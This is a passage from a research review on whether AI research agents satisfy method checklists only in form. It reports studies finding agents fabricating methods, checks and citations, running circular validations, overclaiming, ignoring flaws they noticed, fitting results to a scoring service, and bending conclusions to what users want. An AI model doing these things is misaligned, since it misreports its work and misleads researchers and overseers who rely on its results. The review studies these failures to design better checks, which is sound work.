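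Goldberg and colleagues separately tested whether better justifications alone could raise scores. They had another language model revise the justifications in the authors' original answers using the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. The model made three attempts per paper and kept the highest-scoring version of each justification. The assistant then scored those versions several more times, so that one lucky score could not explain the gain. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

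The model made up some of the new justifications. It described computing hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original answers, and it gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks. It read only the text and did not follow links, so it couldn't discover that the repository didn't exist. But it had the paper, so it could have noticed that the hardware appeared nowhere in it.

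### Which findings should carry over to agents

People and research agents face different pressures, which is one objection to drawing on this record. A scientist who invents a result may lose her career, whereas an agent has no reputation of its own, only its developer's. An agent can also try far more analyses than a person can. Both differences suggest that agents could game checks more than people do.

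Other differences could make agents less likely than humans to hide unfavourable results. An agent doesn't need publications to keep its job, so it may have less reason to hide them if nobody rewards favourable ones. Part of the human pattern also comes from journals that prefer significant findings. A single agent run has no such filter, though a user who runs the agent ten times and keeps the best report creates one. Figures such as the 16% of missing insignificant results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents will leave such results out.

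The statistical findings should carry over fully to AI agents. A pre-trend test with low power misses a trend just as often when an agent runs it. Results are also likely to pile up just past a threshold wherever an agent knows the threshold, gains by passing it and has several defensible ways to compute the number.

The ARRIVE checklist would probably fail differently with AI agents. Many authors presumably left items out because they were busy or didn't see the point, whereas an agent can write a sentence for every item in seconds. Its reports would look far more complete than the papers in PLOS ONE, but a sentence about an item would be even weaker evidence that the agent had done what it described.

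The NeurIPS experiment is the closest to what research agents do, because one language model wrote the answers and another judged them. It used models from 2024, and a judge that can open links would reject a placeholder address. But any judge that scores an account of the work without access to the work still has the same problem.

Dreber and colleagues' method could work better on agents than on people. A laboratory can have its agents run placebo tests in many studies and count how many of the reported results are significant. It would need about 900 independent tests to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 3.1% from the expected 5%. At eight tests per report, that is about 115 reports, or more if results within a report are correlated. A count lower than expected would show that some reports left results out, but not which ones.

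## How often do AI research agents report checks without substance?

The evidence so far suggests that AI research agents report checks without substance quite often. Fei and colleagues had an AI judge examine the run records of 800 studies by research agents. In 69% of them, it found circular validation, in which an agent typically tests a model against its own assumptions. In 82.5%, the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the conclusion unchanged. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the audit was designed to find failures, but studies with other methods also suggest that the problem is common.

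### Eight hundred runs and one judge

Several of the earlier examples of checks that cannot fail come from AutoResearchEval, a collection by Fei and colleagues. They started with 5,878 scientific papers, dropped those that relied purely on laboratory work or on data that isn't public, and built 100 tasks across seven fields from the rest. One task is to determine whether ground temperature is a valid stand-in for air temperature in cities, and another is to work out how pores form and escape in 3D-printed metal.

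Eight combinations of a language model and a harness (the program that lets the model run commands and edit files) tried each task once. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini. Each run could last up to four hours, plus an hour for setup.

The instructions for the 70 tasks without a numerical target were much like a method checklist. The agent had to name a result that would refute its hypothesis, weigh at least one alternative explanation, and list what it had not tested. At the end, it had to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer and append a review naming the weakest point.

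The judge was Claude Opus 5, running as an agent that could open a run's files and repeat its calculations. It first wrote a free-form critique of the run. A second pass then matched each criticism to one of 45 failure patterns, or to none.

Three human experts labelled 50 runs. The judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that read only the transcript scored 0.53. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.85, after five rounds of refining the definitions.

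The table lists the patterns closest to compliance in form only. One run can show several of them. The rates count only failures that the judge treated as established.

| Failure pattern | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | Finds a serious flaw during review but does not fix it before delivery | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming | Exaggerates its findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
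| Implementation discrepancy | Describes a method that its code does not implement | 72.1% |
| Circular validation | Tests a model on data generated from its own assumptions, or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | Designs the study so that the hypothesis cannot fail | 44.6% |
| Superficial self-review | Goes through the review without evaluating the work critically | 39.9% |
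| Fabricated method or citation | Invents experimental steps or sources while writing the report | 39.0% |
| "Honest-but-hollow" output | Delivers a well-formatted paper without real insight or substance | 7.8% |

None of the study's patterns is specific to selective reporting of robustness checks. The closest, overclaiming, also includes plain exaggeration, so the study can't show how many agents reported only the checks that passed.

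### Methods that exist only in the report

A mismatch between what an agent reports and what its code does can be serious. One agent studying gravitational waves wrote that it had used a published, highly accurate calculation of the energy the waves carry away. Its code instead used a simpler formula with coefficients the agent had typed in, and the main conclusion followed from those coefficients.

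Agents also report checks they never did. One agent compared two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, to see how far each pointed to environment or heredity. It reported a "robustness check" in which it had catalogued every explicit note about environment in Dugdale (30 items) and every claim about heredity in Estabrook (14 items). The run record contains no such catalogue. The code has only 10 environmental and 11 hereditarian features, each of which the agent had scored itself as 0, 0.5 or 1.

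A language model can count items by reading, so missing code alone doesn't prove that the agent made up the check. But the agent also wrote that it had coded both texts in full, while its log shows that the text it downloaded was cut off, so it could not have catalogued every item. An automated grader that did not compare the report with the code gave this study full marks on every dimension.

The clearest evidence from human auditors also concerns fabrication. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each. Two of the researchers jointly inspected every paper and its files. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code. These figures are more reliable than most of the rates in the table because it is much easier to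 determine whether a number matches a file than whether a review was superficial.

Rates also varied widely between agents in AutoResearchEval. The judge found fabricated methods or citations in 14 of 100 runs with Opus 4.8 and in 66 of 100 with GPT-5 mini. It counted fabricated results as a separate pattern, and found them in 3 to 36 runs, depending on the agent. An overall fabrication rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular agent fabricates.

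*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, rather than invented ones. A reviewer who only searches the files for such a number will find it and accept the claim. Most claims that the study's own strict checker could not certify turned out to be traceable, so a failed check doesn't prove that a claim is unsupported.

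These problems are hard to see without the files. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review the papers with access to the files, the average fell by 0.85 points. The reviewers and guidelines also differed, so access to the files may explain only part of the drop.

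### Checks that ran but could not fail

Circular validation, unlike fabrication, was about equally common in all eight combinations. The judge found it in 64 to 74 of each model's 100 runs, a spread that chance alone could produce. Opus 4.8, which fabricated methods least often, still had 65 such runs. If this holds more widely, switching to a stronger model will remove many fabricated checks but few circular ones.

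The tasks probably account for part of the 69%. An agent with four hours and no 3D printer can't observe pores forming in metal, so unless it finds suitable data, it has to use a simulation, which may well be circular. Agents that work in a company's own codebase, where they can run real experiments, may do this less often.

The 44.6% rate of unfalsifiable hypotheses is striking because the instructions required agents to name a result that would refute their hypothesis. Some agents met this requirement in form only, as with the 50% threshold for an established research field.

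A report can also overclaim even when every number in it is correct. One agent compared two programs for detecting objects in images on a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1. The ordinary detector scored 0.015 and the agent's version 0.150, while a usable detector should score well above 0.5. The agent led with a 9.8-fold improvement and argued that the relative comparison was the robust finding. Both detectors had failed, so the ratio was little evidence of whether the method would help a working detector.

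Despite these rates, the judge labelled only 7.8% of runs "honest-but-hollow". In another 11.3%, it raised the problem but qualified it. The low figure doesn't mean that most reports had substance, because the labelling pass could match each criticism to only one pattern. A criticism that a simulation produced its own conclusion would usually have counted as circular validation, so the hollow label was probably left for runs in which the judge also made a more general criticism.

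### Reviews that change nothing

An agent may never carry out its self-review. One agent studied how to recover local detail from coarse simulated observations. Its required record had fields for the weakest point of the work and for what would change the agent's mind. The agent submitted the record with a note that both fields were "to be filled in" at the review stage. Its report also had no review or limitations section.

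A person would spot this immediately, but software that only tests whether the fields contain text would pass it. The instructions told agents to save a preliminary version of this record as soon as they had a first result, so the agent may have left that version in place by mistake. The rest of the study was reasonably careful, and the agent reported that one of the claims it tested did not hold up.

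More often, the agent found a serious problem but didn't fix it. One example is the earlier forecasting run, in which a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The agent had predicted the energy load of heating and cooling systems from real data and kept the training and test periods properly apart. In its review, it wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. Retraining the network might have made the comparison interpretable. Adding a persistence forecast, which the agent's own review had called for, would have taken one more line.

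Someone who reads only the abstract will believe the result, because this report doesn't disclose that it is worthless until later. The disclosure has some value, but a judge who gives credit for a critical self-review would reward this agent for a criticism that had no effect on the claim.

The study's design makes uncorrected flaws look more common than they might otherwise be. The instructions required agents to name a weakest point and append it to the report, but not to repair it, though they did require agents to hedge the one-sentence conclusion if the evidence was weak. The judge had an explicit rule to treat any flaw that an agent named but did not correct as a problem. An agent that followed its instructions exactly could therefore easily be counted in the 82.5%.

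Comparing models by how often they leave noticed flaws uncorrected can also mislead, because a model that notices fewer flaws has fewer to leave uncorrected. Gemini 3.5 Flash left flaws uncorrected in the fewest runs, 60 of 100, but 54 of its reviews were superficial. Opus 4.8's reviews were more critical, with only 18 superficial, but it left flaws uncorrected in 84 runs, and serious flaws still reached the final report.

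*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) provides better evidence that agents notice problems without acting on them. Researchers removed the data that supported the correct answer to a scientific question and checked whether agents changed their answer. Agents often reported that the data no longer supported an answer and then gave the original one anyway. With the data removed, agents running Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. When the researchers instead altered the data to support a different answer, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the old answer. A scientist may have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict.

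*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a language model to label each step of an agent's work as, for example, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In only 26% of runs, the agent revised a belief after evidence had refuted it. These labels also come from a model, but it was classifying steps and was not instructed to look for flaws.

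### How far to trust the rates

The judge in AutoResearchEval was instructed to list 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and an automatic checker normally rejected a critique with fewer than 28. The critique also had to include at least ten problems with the execution and at least three with the self-review. If a critique fell short, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. The judge could submit a shorter list when a run had little to criticise, for instance because a single fatal bug had ended it.

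This procedure makes a clean result almost impossible, even for an excellent study. The judge had to support each problem with evidence, such as a line number or an exact value, and describe the run's strengths. These rules make it harder to invent problems, but they don't stop a judge from treating a minor weakness as a failure to fill a quota.

AutoResearchEval has no comparison with human work, so its rates can't show whether agents do worse than people. If the same judge examined the code and data behind 100 published papers and found overclaiming in 70% of them, the agents' 78.1% would be close to the human rate. If it found overclaiming in only 10%, that would suggest agents overclaim far more often than people do.

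The published test of the judge also suggests that the overall rates may be too high. If the judge's accuracy, precision and recall pool all patterns and runs, they imply that the experts marked about 11 of the 45 patterns per run in their sample, and the judge about 10. Across all 800 runs, the judge marked almost 16 per run, although the sample was supposed to reflect the whole collection. Perhaps the judge accepted weaker evidence in the main audit, or the two counts followed different rules. If experts would have found about 11 per run throughout, the published rates are on average nearly 50% too high.

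Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for individual patterns, so nobody can correct each pattern's rate separately. They treat patterns that depend on judging an agent's reasoning as less certain, including superficial self-review and uncorrected self-awareness. The highest rate in the table is therefore among the less reliable ones. The test also used the same 50 runs on which the experts had refined the definitions, so agreement might be somewhat lower on new runs.

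Time pressure may also explain some of the failures. All runs had fixed limits on time and text, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect from these limits. But similar behaviour appears without a time limit. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers gave nine agents substantial computing power, no imposed deadline and up to five retries, then manually reviewed 64 of the 105 submissions. They repeatedly saw agents treat limited checks as proof of meeting broader requirements, or document a shortfall instead of trying to fix it.

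Each agent also ran each task only once. This matters little for a rate across all 800 runs, but it means that an agent's failure on a particular task could be either a one-off or something it does regularly.

### Why almost no agent gamed its review score

One of the 45 patterns is deliberate gaming of the review, in which an agent exploits an automated judge's biases or relies too heavily on automated scores. The judge found one case in 800 runs, and it was borderline. The agent had claimed that students' plans for an ideal city reveal their misconceptions about urban geography. It supported this claim with a classifier score of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, but the classifier ran on simulated data in which the agent had set the strength of the effect by hand. The agent relied on this score but did not try to fool a judge.

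The simplest explanation for this near-absence is that the agents never saw the judge's criteria and received no score for their methods that they could have tried to raise. The judge examined the runs only after they had ended.

On the 30 tasks with a numerical target, agents could submit answers to a scoring service, and some exploited it. One agent, which was building a detector for attacks on computer networks, called the service 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data. The judge found this kind of fitting to the grader, or leaks of test data, in 81 runs. That is 10.1% of all runs, but it would be about a third of the 240 runs with a numerical target if all the cases occurred there.

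*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on task-specific ones.

AutoResearchEval can't show what agents would do if they knew how a judge would score their methods, because all agents on the open-ended tasks received the same instructions. Testing this would require a randomised comparison like the one suggested earlier, in which only half the agents receive the checklist.

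## Do the agents game the requirements, or do they lack the skill to meet them?

Agents do both, sometimes at different steps of the same study. In controlled experiments, some agents made poor method choices that gained them nothing, which suggests habit or lack of skill. Others reached one conclusion when the user asked a neutral question and the opposite conclusion when the user asked them to support it, which lack of skill can't explain. There is less evidence on what agents do to raise a score, because few of these experiments varied what the agent stood to gain.

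### What would tell the two apart

A lab can test whether agents are gaming a requirement by changing what they expect the judge to check, which should affect gaming but not lack of skill. Suppose 40% of its agents' ablations are empty, like the one in the image classifier example that switched off all the extra practice. The lab could rerun the tasks, telling half of the agents that the judge only looks for a table headed "ablation" and the other half that the judge reads the code. If 40% of the ablations are still empty in both groups, the agents probably don't know how to build a better one. If the share falls to 5% among the agents that expect the judge to read the code, they already knew how. Both groups would need the same explanation of what an ablation is for, because otherwise telling one group that the judge reads the code might teach that group what a real ablation requires.

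The direction of the mistakes is a weaker clue. An agent that misunderstands its tools should make some mistakes that help its claim and some that hurt it, but if it looks for errors mainly when a result is disappointing, it will tend to fix the ones that hurt. Suppose it makes ten of each, then fixes eight that hurt the claim and only two that help. Eight of the remaining ten favour the claim, although the agent never tried to mislead anyone.

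An agent may also not respond to an incentive because training has already made the behaviour a habit. The lab's experiment would then suggest a lack of skill, even though an earlier incentive caused the behaviour.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, draw a similar distinction. An analyst has intelligence if she can reach the correct conclusion from the data, and integrity if the evidence alone determines her conclusion. They note that the two failures are hard to tell apart afterwards, because people accused of bending a result often say they made an honest mistake or followed standard practice. Their solution is to keep the data and the question fixed and change only a hint about the result the user wants. Such a hint should not affect the answer at all, unlike the choices that a robustness check varies.

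### The first four on the list

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports controlled tests of two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that the underlying models could not have seen in their training text. The system has to develop a program that predicts whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

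In one test, the system had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate its method. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard, but they had meaningless names, and Luo and colleagues shuffled the list for every run. The list also showed the best score so far on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. A system could use these scores to pick easy datasets and make its results look more impressive.

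Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random choice would produce those four about once in 4,800 runs. Habit explains this much better than cherry-picking, which a reader might well suspect on seeing four of 20 datasets selected for no good reason. Because of the shuffling, the first four were on average no easier than the rest. When Luo and colleagues removed the scores that showed which datasets were easy, the system still chose the first four in 79.6% of 927 runs, so its choice hardly depended on the information that cherry-picking requires.

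The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. Without them, it chose datasets fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. When it could see the scores, that share rose to 47.1%. This looks more like cherry-picking, but there are other explanations. A system might take a high score as a sign that a dataset is well established, and a high score is also harder to beat. The AI Scientist v2 was only proposing studies at this stage, so it had no results of its own to protect.

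A test with two accuracy measures again pointed to habit in Agent Laboratory. One measure gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. Both were equally reasonable, but Luo and colleagues corrupted some test labels to make one of them come out lower. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The logs show that it settled on the shape measure while planning, before it had any results to choose between.

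In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that used the data as instructed could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. They found no system that trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own in 5 of its 20 runs, and it reported 100% accuracy in 3 of those 5. The resulting papers did not always disclose the switch. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run and recorded faster training as the reason in its log. Small invented datasets are quicker to process and often easier to score well on, so this test can't show which advantage led the systems to switch.

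### The run with the best test score

Both systems followed the score much more closely when they chose among their own experiments. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on one set of data, choose between versions using a second (the validation data), and keep a third (the test data) only for the final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score is partly luck and overstates how well the version works.

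Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. Each system has a component that picks the most promising candidate, and they ran it ten times per project. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and ran the component again.

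If the component had ignored the test data, its choices would have stayed the same. Instead, the share of trials in which it picked the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5% in Agent Laboratory and from 82.0% to 31.5% in The AI Scientist v2. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results, but it did so in 49.0% of trials once that candidate had the best test score.

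Changing the score changed the choice, as we would expect if the agent were gaming the requirement, but this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The developers built a component to pick the most promising experiment and let it see the test scores. The result can still mislead readers. Suppose five versions of a method are all truly 80% accurate, and each test score has an independent chance error of about one percentage point. The best of the five scores will average about 81.2%, so chance alone would produce a gain as large as the one in the classifier example.

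The systems and most of their underlying models are old. Luo and colleagues had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its developer had withdrawn it. Newer models may no longer pick the first four datasets on a list, but they are less certain to fix the selection problem, since the component that chooses would still have access to the test scores.

### A known answer and a stated wish

Allen and Peterson tested newer models on simulated data, so they knew the correct answer. The data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, so the average increase across all six was about 4.2% by the end. A competent but simple analysis averages over the whole period after the merger and gives an estimate of about 2%.

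Fourteen models from four companies analysed the data under three prompts. In the first, the user asked the model to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In the second, the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, and in the third, that they did not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and then did the same with identical data relabelled as shop revenues, which gave 2,160 responses.

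To measure integrity, Allen and Peterson calculated how much of a model's estimate disappeared when the user wanted to show no increase:

compliance = (estimate under the neutral prompt − estimate under pressure) / estimate under the neutral prompt.

For example, a model whose estimate falls from 4% to 1% has a compliance of 0.75. Lower compliance counts as higher integrity.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted their estimates the most. When the user wanted to show no increase, estimates from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply. The pattern also held in the relabelled data. Lack of skill can't explain why a model gets close to the truth under one prompt but moves away from it under another, with the same data and tools.

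The trade-off between accuracy and integrity is less certain than the shift itself. A weak model that always compares raw average prices might report a 15% increase under every prompt. Its compliance would be zero, so it would appear to have perfect integrity, although it may have been able to do only one analysis. Allen and Peterson themselves suggest that simpler models may be too crude to respond to framing. If so, a weak model's low compliance score is little reason to trust it.

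Their comparison of estimates also counts a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. Suppose a model calculates an increase of 1.8% under two prompts, but under one of them concludes that there was no effect because the increase is too small to matter. The comparison would show a drop from 1.8% to zero, although only the interpretation changed. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show whether the models changed their analyses or their interpretation of the results.

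One could also object that a user who wants to "show" something is asking for an argument, so a helpful model has reason to provide one. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can change its presentation to suit the user and still report the same findings. That seems right for research, where readers take an estimate as a finding, not as one side of a debate. Still, the models were responding to something close to an instruction. The experiment offered no reward for pleasing the user, although earlier training may have taught the models to please users.

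### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured estimates and verdicts separately. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already tested this hypothesis on the same data.

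Each agent completed 20 runs with each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis. The third, which Alizadeh and colleagues call confirmatory, told it to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The counts below come from an earlier version of the paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*.

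| Agent and prompt | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | Average share of estimates significantly in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 18.6% |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, stated belief | 4 of 20 | 26.5% |
| Codex, confirmatory | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

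The jump from 10% to 90% support concerns only Claude Code. Its analyses did change under the confirmatory prompt. For example, the share of its models that used ordinary linear regression fell from 60% to 22%. But its estimates changed little overall, and the modest rise in favourable ones could be due to chance. The true answer is unknown, so "supported" may be right, but such similar evidence can hardly justify opposite verdicts.

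Claude Code could write a favourable report from the estimates it already had. An average run with the neutral prompt produced 53 estimates, although the agent's plans implied only about 20. Nearly a fifth of the 53, about ten, were significant in the hypothesised direction. An agent that reports those ten and plays down the rest can fill a table with results that support the claim.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, for instance that at least four of six estimates are significant in the expected direction. In the earlier version, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans under the neutral prompt contained an explicit rule, compared with 8 of 20 under the confirmatory prompt.

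This small decline can't explain the jump. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule in the plan supported the hypothesis, and only two of the nine without one did. If those rates had stayed the same under the confirmatory prompt, where eight runs had a rule and 12 didn't, about three runs would have supported the hypothesis. Instead, 18 did, including at least six of the eight with a rule and at least ten of the 12 without one.

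The agent's use of its rule changed more. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule never mentioned it in their conclusion. In a few runs, the agent openly switched to an easier standard. One run introduced a new rule at the end, based on 16 of 18 main estimates pointing in the expected direction. Those estimates share the same data, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks.

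All eight runs would have passed a checklist item that requires a decision rule in the plan. To catch the problem, a judge would have to apply each run's rule to its results and compare the outcome with the verdict.

Codex's results are a reason not to overstate the role of explicit rules. None of its neutral plans contained one, yet the confirmatory prompt barely changed its verdicts. Something else must have made Codex less responsive, but the experiment doesn't show what. Twenty runs per prompt are also too few to rule out small or moderate effects, such as an influence of the stated belief.

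### Steering runs that pass an audit

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether an AI auditor can filter out steered results. Four models analysed three datasets, on skin colour and red cards in football, AI assistance and programming time, and television news and political views. Some prompts described the hypothesis neutrally, some described it as plausible or implausible, and others encouraged the agent to search for support, either within conventional practice or more aggressively. The auditor read the transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and judged whether the analysis was sound. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs.

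Encouraging agents to search for support changed their conclusions much more than describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible, which had only a modest effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive search prompt than under the most sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. The gap was smaller among runs that passed the audit, but it was still present.

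Bertran and colleagues also cite a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, as evidence that models can fit their conclusions to what a researcher seems to want.

The auditor's rejections help to separate lack of skill from the effect of instructions. With the neutral prompt, the auditor rejected 29% of Qwen3 Coder's runs. That prompt didn't push the model towards a result, so most of these failures probably reflect limited ability. With the most aggressive prompt, the auditor rejected 84%. With the same two prompts, rejections for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 5% to 48%, so this model could usually produce an acceptable analysis but often didn't when the prompt encouraged it to search for support.

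These figures have two weaknesses. The auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed mistakes that it would also make as an analyst. If the transcripts included the prompts, it may also have judged some runs more harshly just because the prompt contained an instruction to search for support.

The steering that passes the audit matters most for checklists, because a checklist covers only one analysis at a time. An agent can search for a specification that supports the claim and then carry it out properly, with suitable standard errors, a correctly calculated confidence interval and working code. The finished analysis satisfies every item on the list and contains no errors, but the problem is that the agent chose the specification for its result.

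The same problem arises when the agent is neutral but the user chooses which report to share. Suppose 30% of sound analyses of a dataset support a hypothesis. A user who does ten independent runs of the agent has about a 97% chance of getting at least one supportive report. All ten reports could deservedly pass the audit, but a reader who receives only the supportive one learns almost nothing from its having passed.

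### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Instructions had the clearest effect in these experiments. Stating a belief changed conclusions little in the two studies that tried it. A user's wish to show a particular result shifted the estimates of several leading models, and an open request to find support shifted Claude Code's verdicts the most. This ordering is only suggestive because the studies used different models and data, and at least one agent, Codex, did not comply. Habit also affects what agents do, at least in the older systems that kept choosing the first items on a list.

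Incentives are the least tested explanation. The reversed test scores come closest to testing it, but no experiment here changed an agent's reward for meeting a method requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues' results from training models on rubrics for medical and scientific answers suggest that such rewards would matter. They don't show how often an agent that can build a good ablation would choose an empty one because it scores just as well.

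Whether an agent games a requirement or lacks the skill to meet it hardly matters to someone reading a single report, because a check done only in form is uninformative either way. The cause matters more to someone combining many reports. Errors from lack of skill may partly cancel out, but results that favor what the user wants all err in the same direction, so averaging a hundred of them would give a precise but wrong answer.

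A lab that wants fewer empty ablations needs to know why its agents produce them. If the agents don't understand ablations, the lab can give them clearer instructions or show them good examples. If they understand ablations but are saving effort, such instructions may mainly tell them what the judge looks for, and the lab should change what earns credit. Penalties may deter an agent that can do better, but one that can't may learn to describe its ablations more vaguely.

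A more capable model is not a general solution either. It should make fewer mistakes from lack of skill, but the more accurate models in Allen and Peterson's experiment were often easier to steer. When the cause is the system's design, as with the selection by test score, the developers can hide the test scores from the component that selects. When the cause is the user's wording, a neutral question helps. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

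Poor results may also reflect missing information. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. The agents exactly matched no more than about 1% of them when given only a description of the methods, but matched all of them when given the original code. Many of the errors came from choices the study had not documented, such as how to treat a code for missing income, and neither training nor penalties would have supplied those details.

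As a practical first test, Allen and Peterson suggest asking the agent the same question with a neutral prompt, one worded to elicit confirmation and one worded to elicit the opposite. If the agent's conclusion changes to match the prompt, the lab should first work on the wording and on how the agent reaches its verdict. If the agent makes the same mistake under all three prompts, better instructions or fuller documentation are a more promising place to start.

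## What kinds of requirement are hard to satisfy in form only?

When an agent has little control over whether it passes a requirement, the requirement is hard to satisfy in form only. Better wording helps, but it matters more who picks the checks, when they pick them, and whether anyone has seen the checks fail when they should. No single requirement blocks all three of fabrication, selection and emptiness, so a good checklist combines several kinds of requirement.

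| Requirement | Mainly blocks | How an agent can still meet it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| State what would count against the claim, and the chance of finding it | Empty checks | Name a rival explanation that nobody believes |
| Count every test and correct for all of them | Selection | Leave a test off the list |
| Trace every number to program output | Fabrication | Attach a real number to the wrong claim |
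| Try the check on cases with known answers | Empty checks | Choose easy cases |
| File the plan before the analysis | Selection | Run the analysis first |
| Let someone draw the checks after the claim is fixed | Selection | Fill the list with checks that always pass |
| Give credit only when all parts of a requirement hold | Empty checks | Fool the judge about the missing part |

### Ask what would count against the claim

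An agent can meet the requirement "include an ablation" with any table that has the right heading. A stricter version could read:

> Name a rival explanation for your result. Plan an ablation that changes only the part that you claim produced the result and keeps everything the rival explanation requires. Before running it, state which outcome would count against your claim and how likely that outcome would be if the rival explanation were right.

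In the image classifier example, the rival explanation is the extra training, so the relevant ablation is the one with randomly drawn pictures. The agent could state in advance that its claim fails unless accuracy drops by at least half a percentage point.

How good this test is depends on how much accuracy varies by chance. Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 0.4 points. If the selection does nothing, comparing one run with one other will still show a drop of at least half a point 19% of the time. Comparing averages of five runs each lowers that to 2.4%. If the selection accounts for the whole gain of 1.2 points, single runs will show the drop 89% of the time and five-run averages 99.7% of the time. A pass is therefore 4.7 times as likely if the selection accounts for the whole gain as if it does nothing when single runs are compared, and 41 times as likely when five-run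 averages are compared.

If the rival explanation were right, the empty ablation would count against the claim only 0.3% of the time, even with five runs each. An agent that has to write down this figure will find it hard to present the ablation as a test.

Asking only for a refuting result is not enough, since many hypotheses in Fei and colleagues' study could not fail. Asking for a probability is stricter, but an agent can still make up the probability or pick an implausible rival. A user who knows the field can prevent the second problem by naming the rival. The judge also has to check that the verdict follows the stated condition, as with Claude Code's decision rules.

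### Count everything the agent tried

Readers cannot tell from a stated failure condition how many other tests the agent ran. In the classifier example, three of twelve checks showed a gain. Suppose the best of them had a p-value of 0.01. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The result is significant if the agent counts only the three checks it reported (a threshold of 0.017), but not if it counts all twelve (a threshold of 0.004).

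*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with such a rule built into its code. The agent receives a dataset, chooses its own question, runs the study and writes the paper. A program tests the agent's output against a list of conditions before the agent can leave the planning or experiment stage. If the output fails a condition, the program returns the reason and the agent keeps working until it passes or runs out of steps.

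Li and colleagues ran the system on 36 real datasets, from earthquake recordings to chest X-rays. The program rejected the agent's work 115 times, and only four runs got through both stages without a rejection. The experiment stage accounted for 87 rejections:

| Condition in the experiment stage | Rejections | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep non-significant analyses out of the paper, apart from the headline result | 51 | 26 |
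| State a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "mixed" | 21 | 16 |
| Choose a headline result from the listed analyses and put it first | 9 | 8 |
| Report the decisive numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Report only numbers that appear in real program output | 1 | 1 |
| Look at the raw data before claiming a positive result | 1 | 1 |
| State how many tests were run, and correct for all of them | 1 | 1 |

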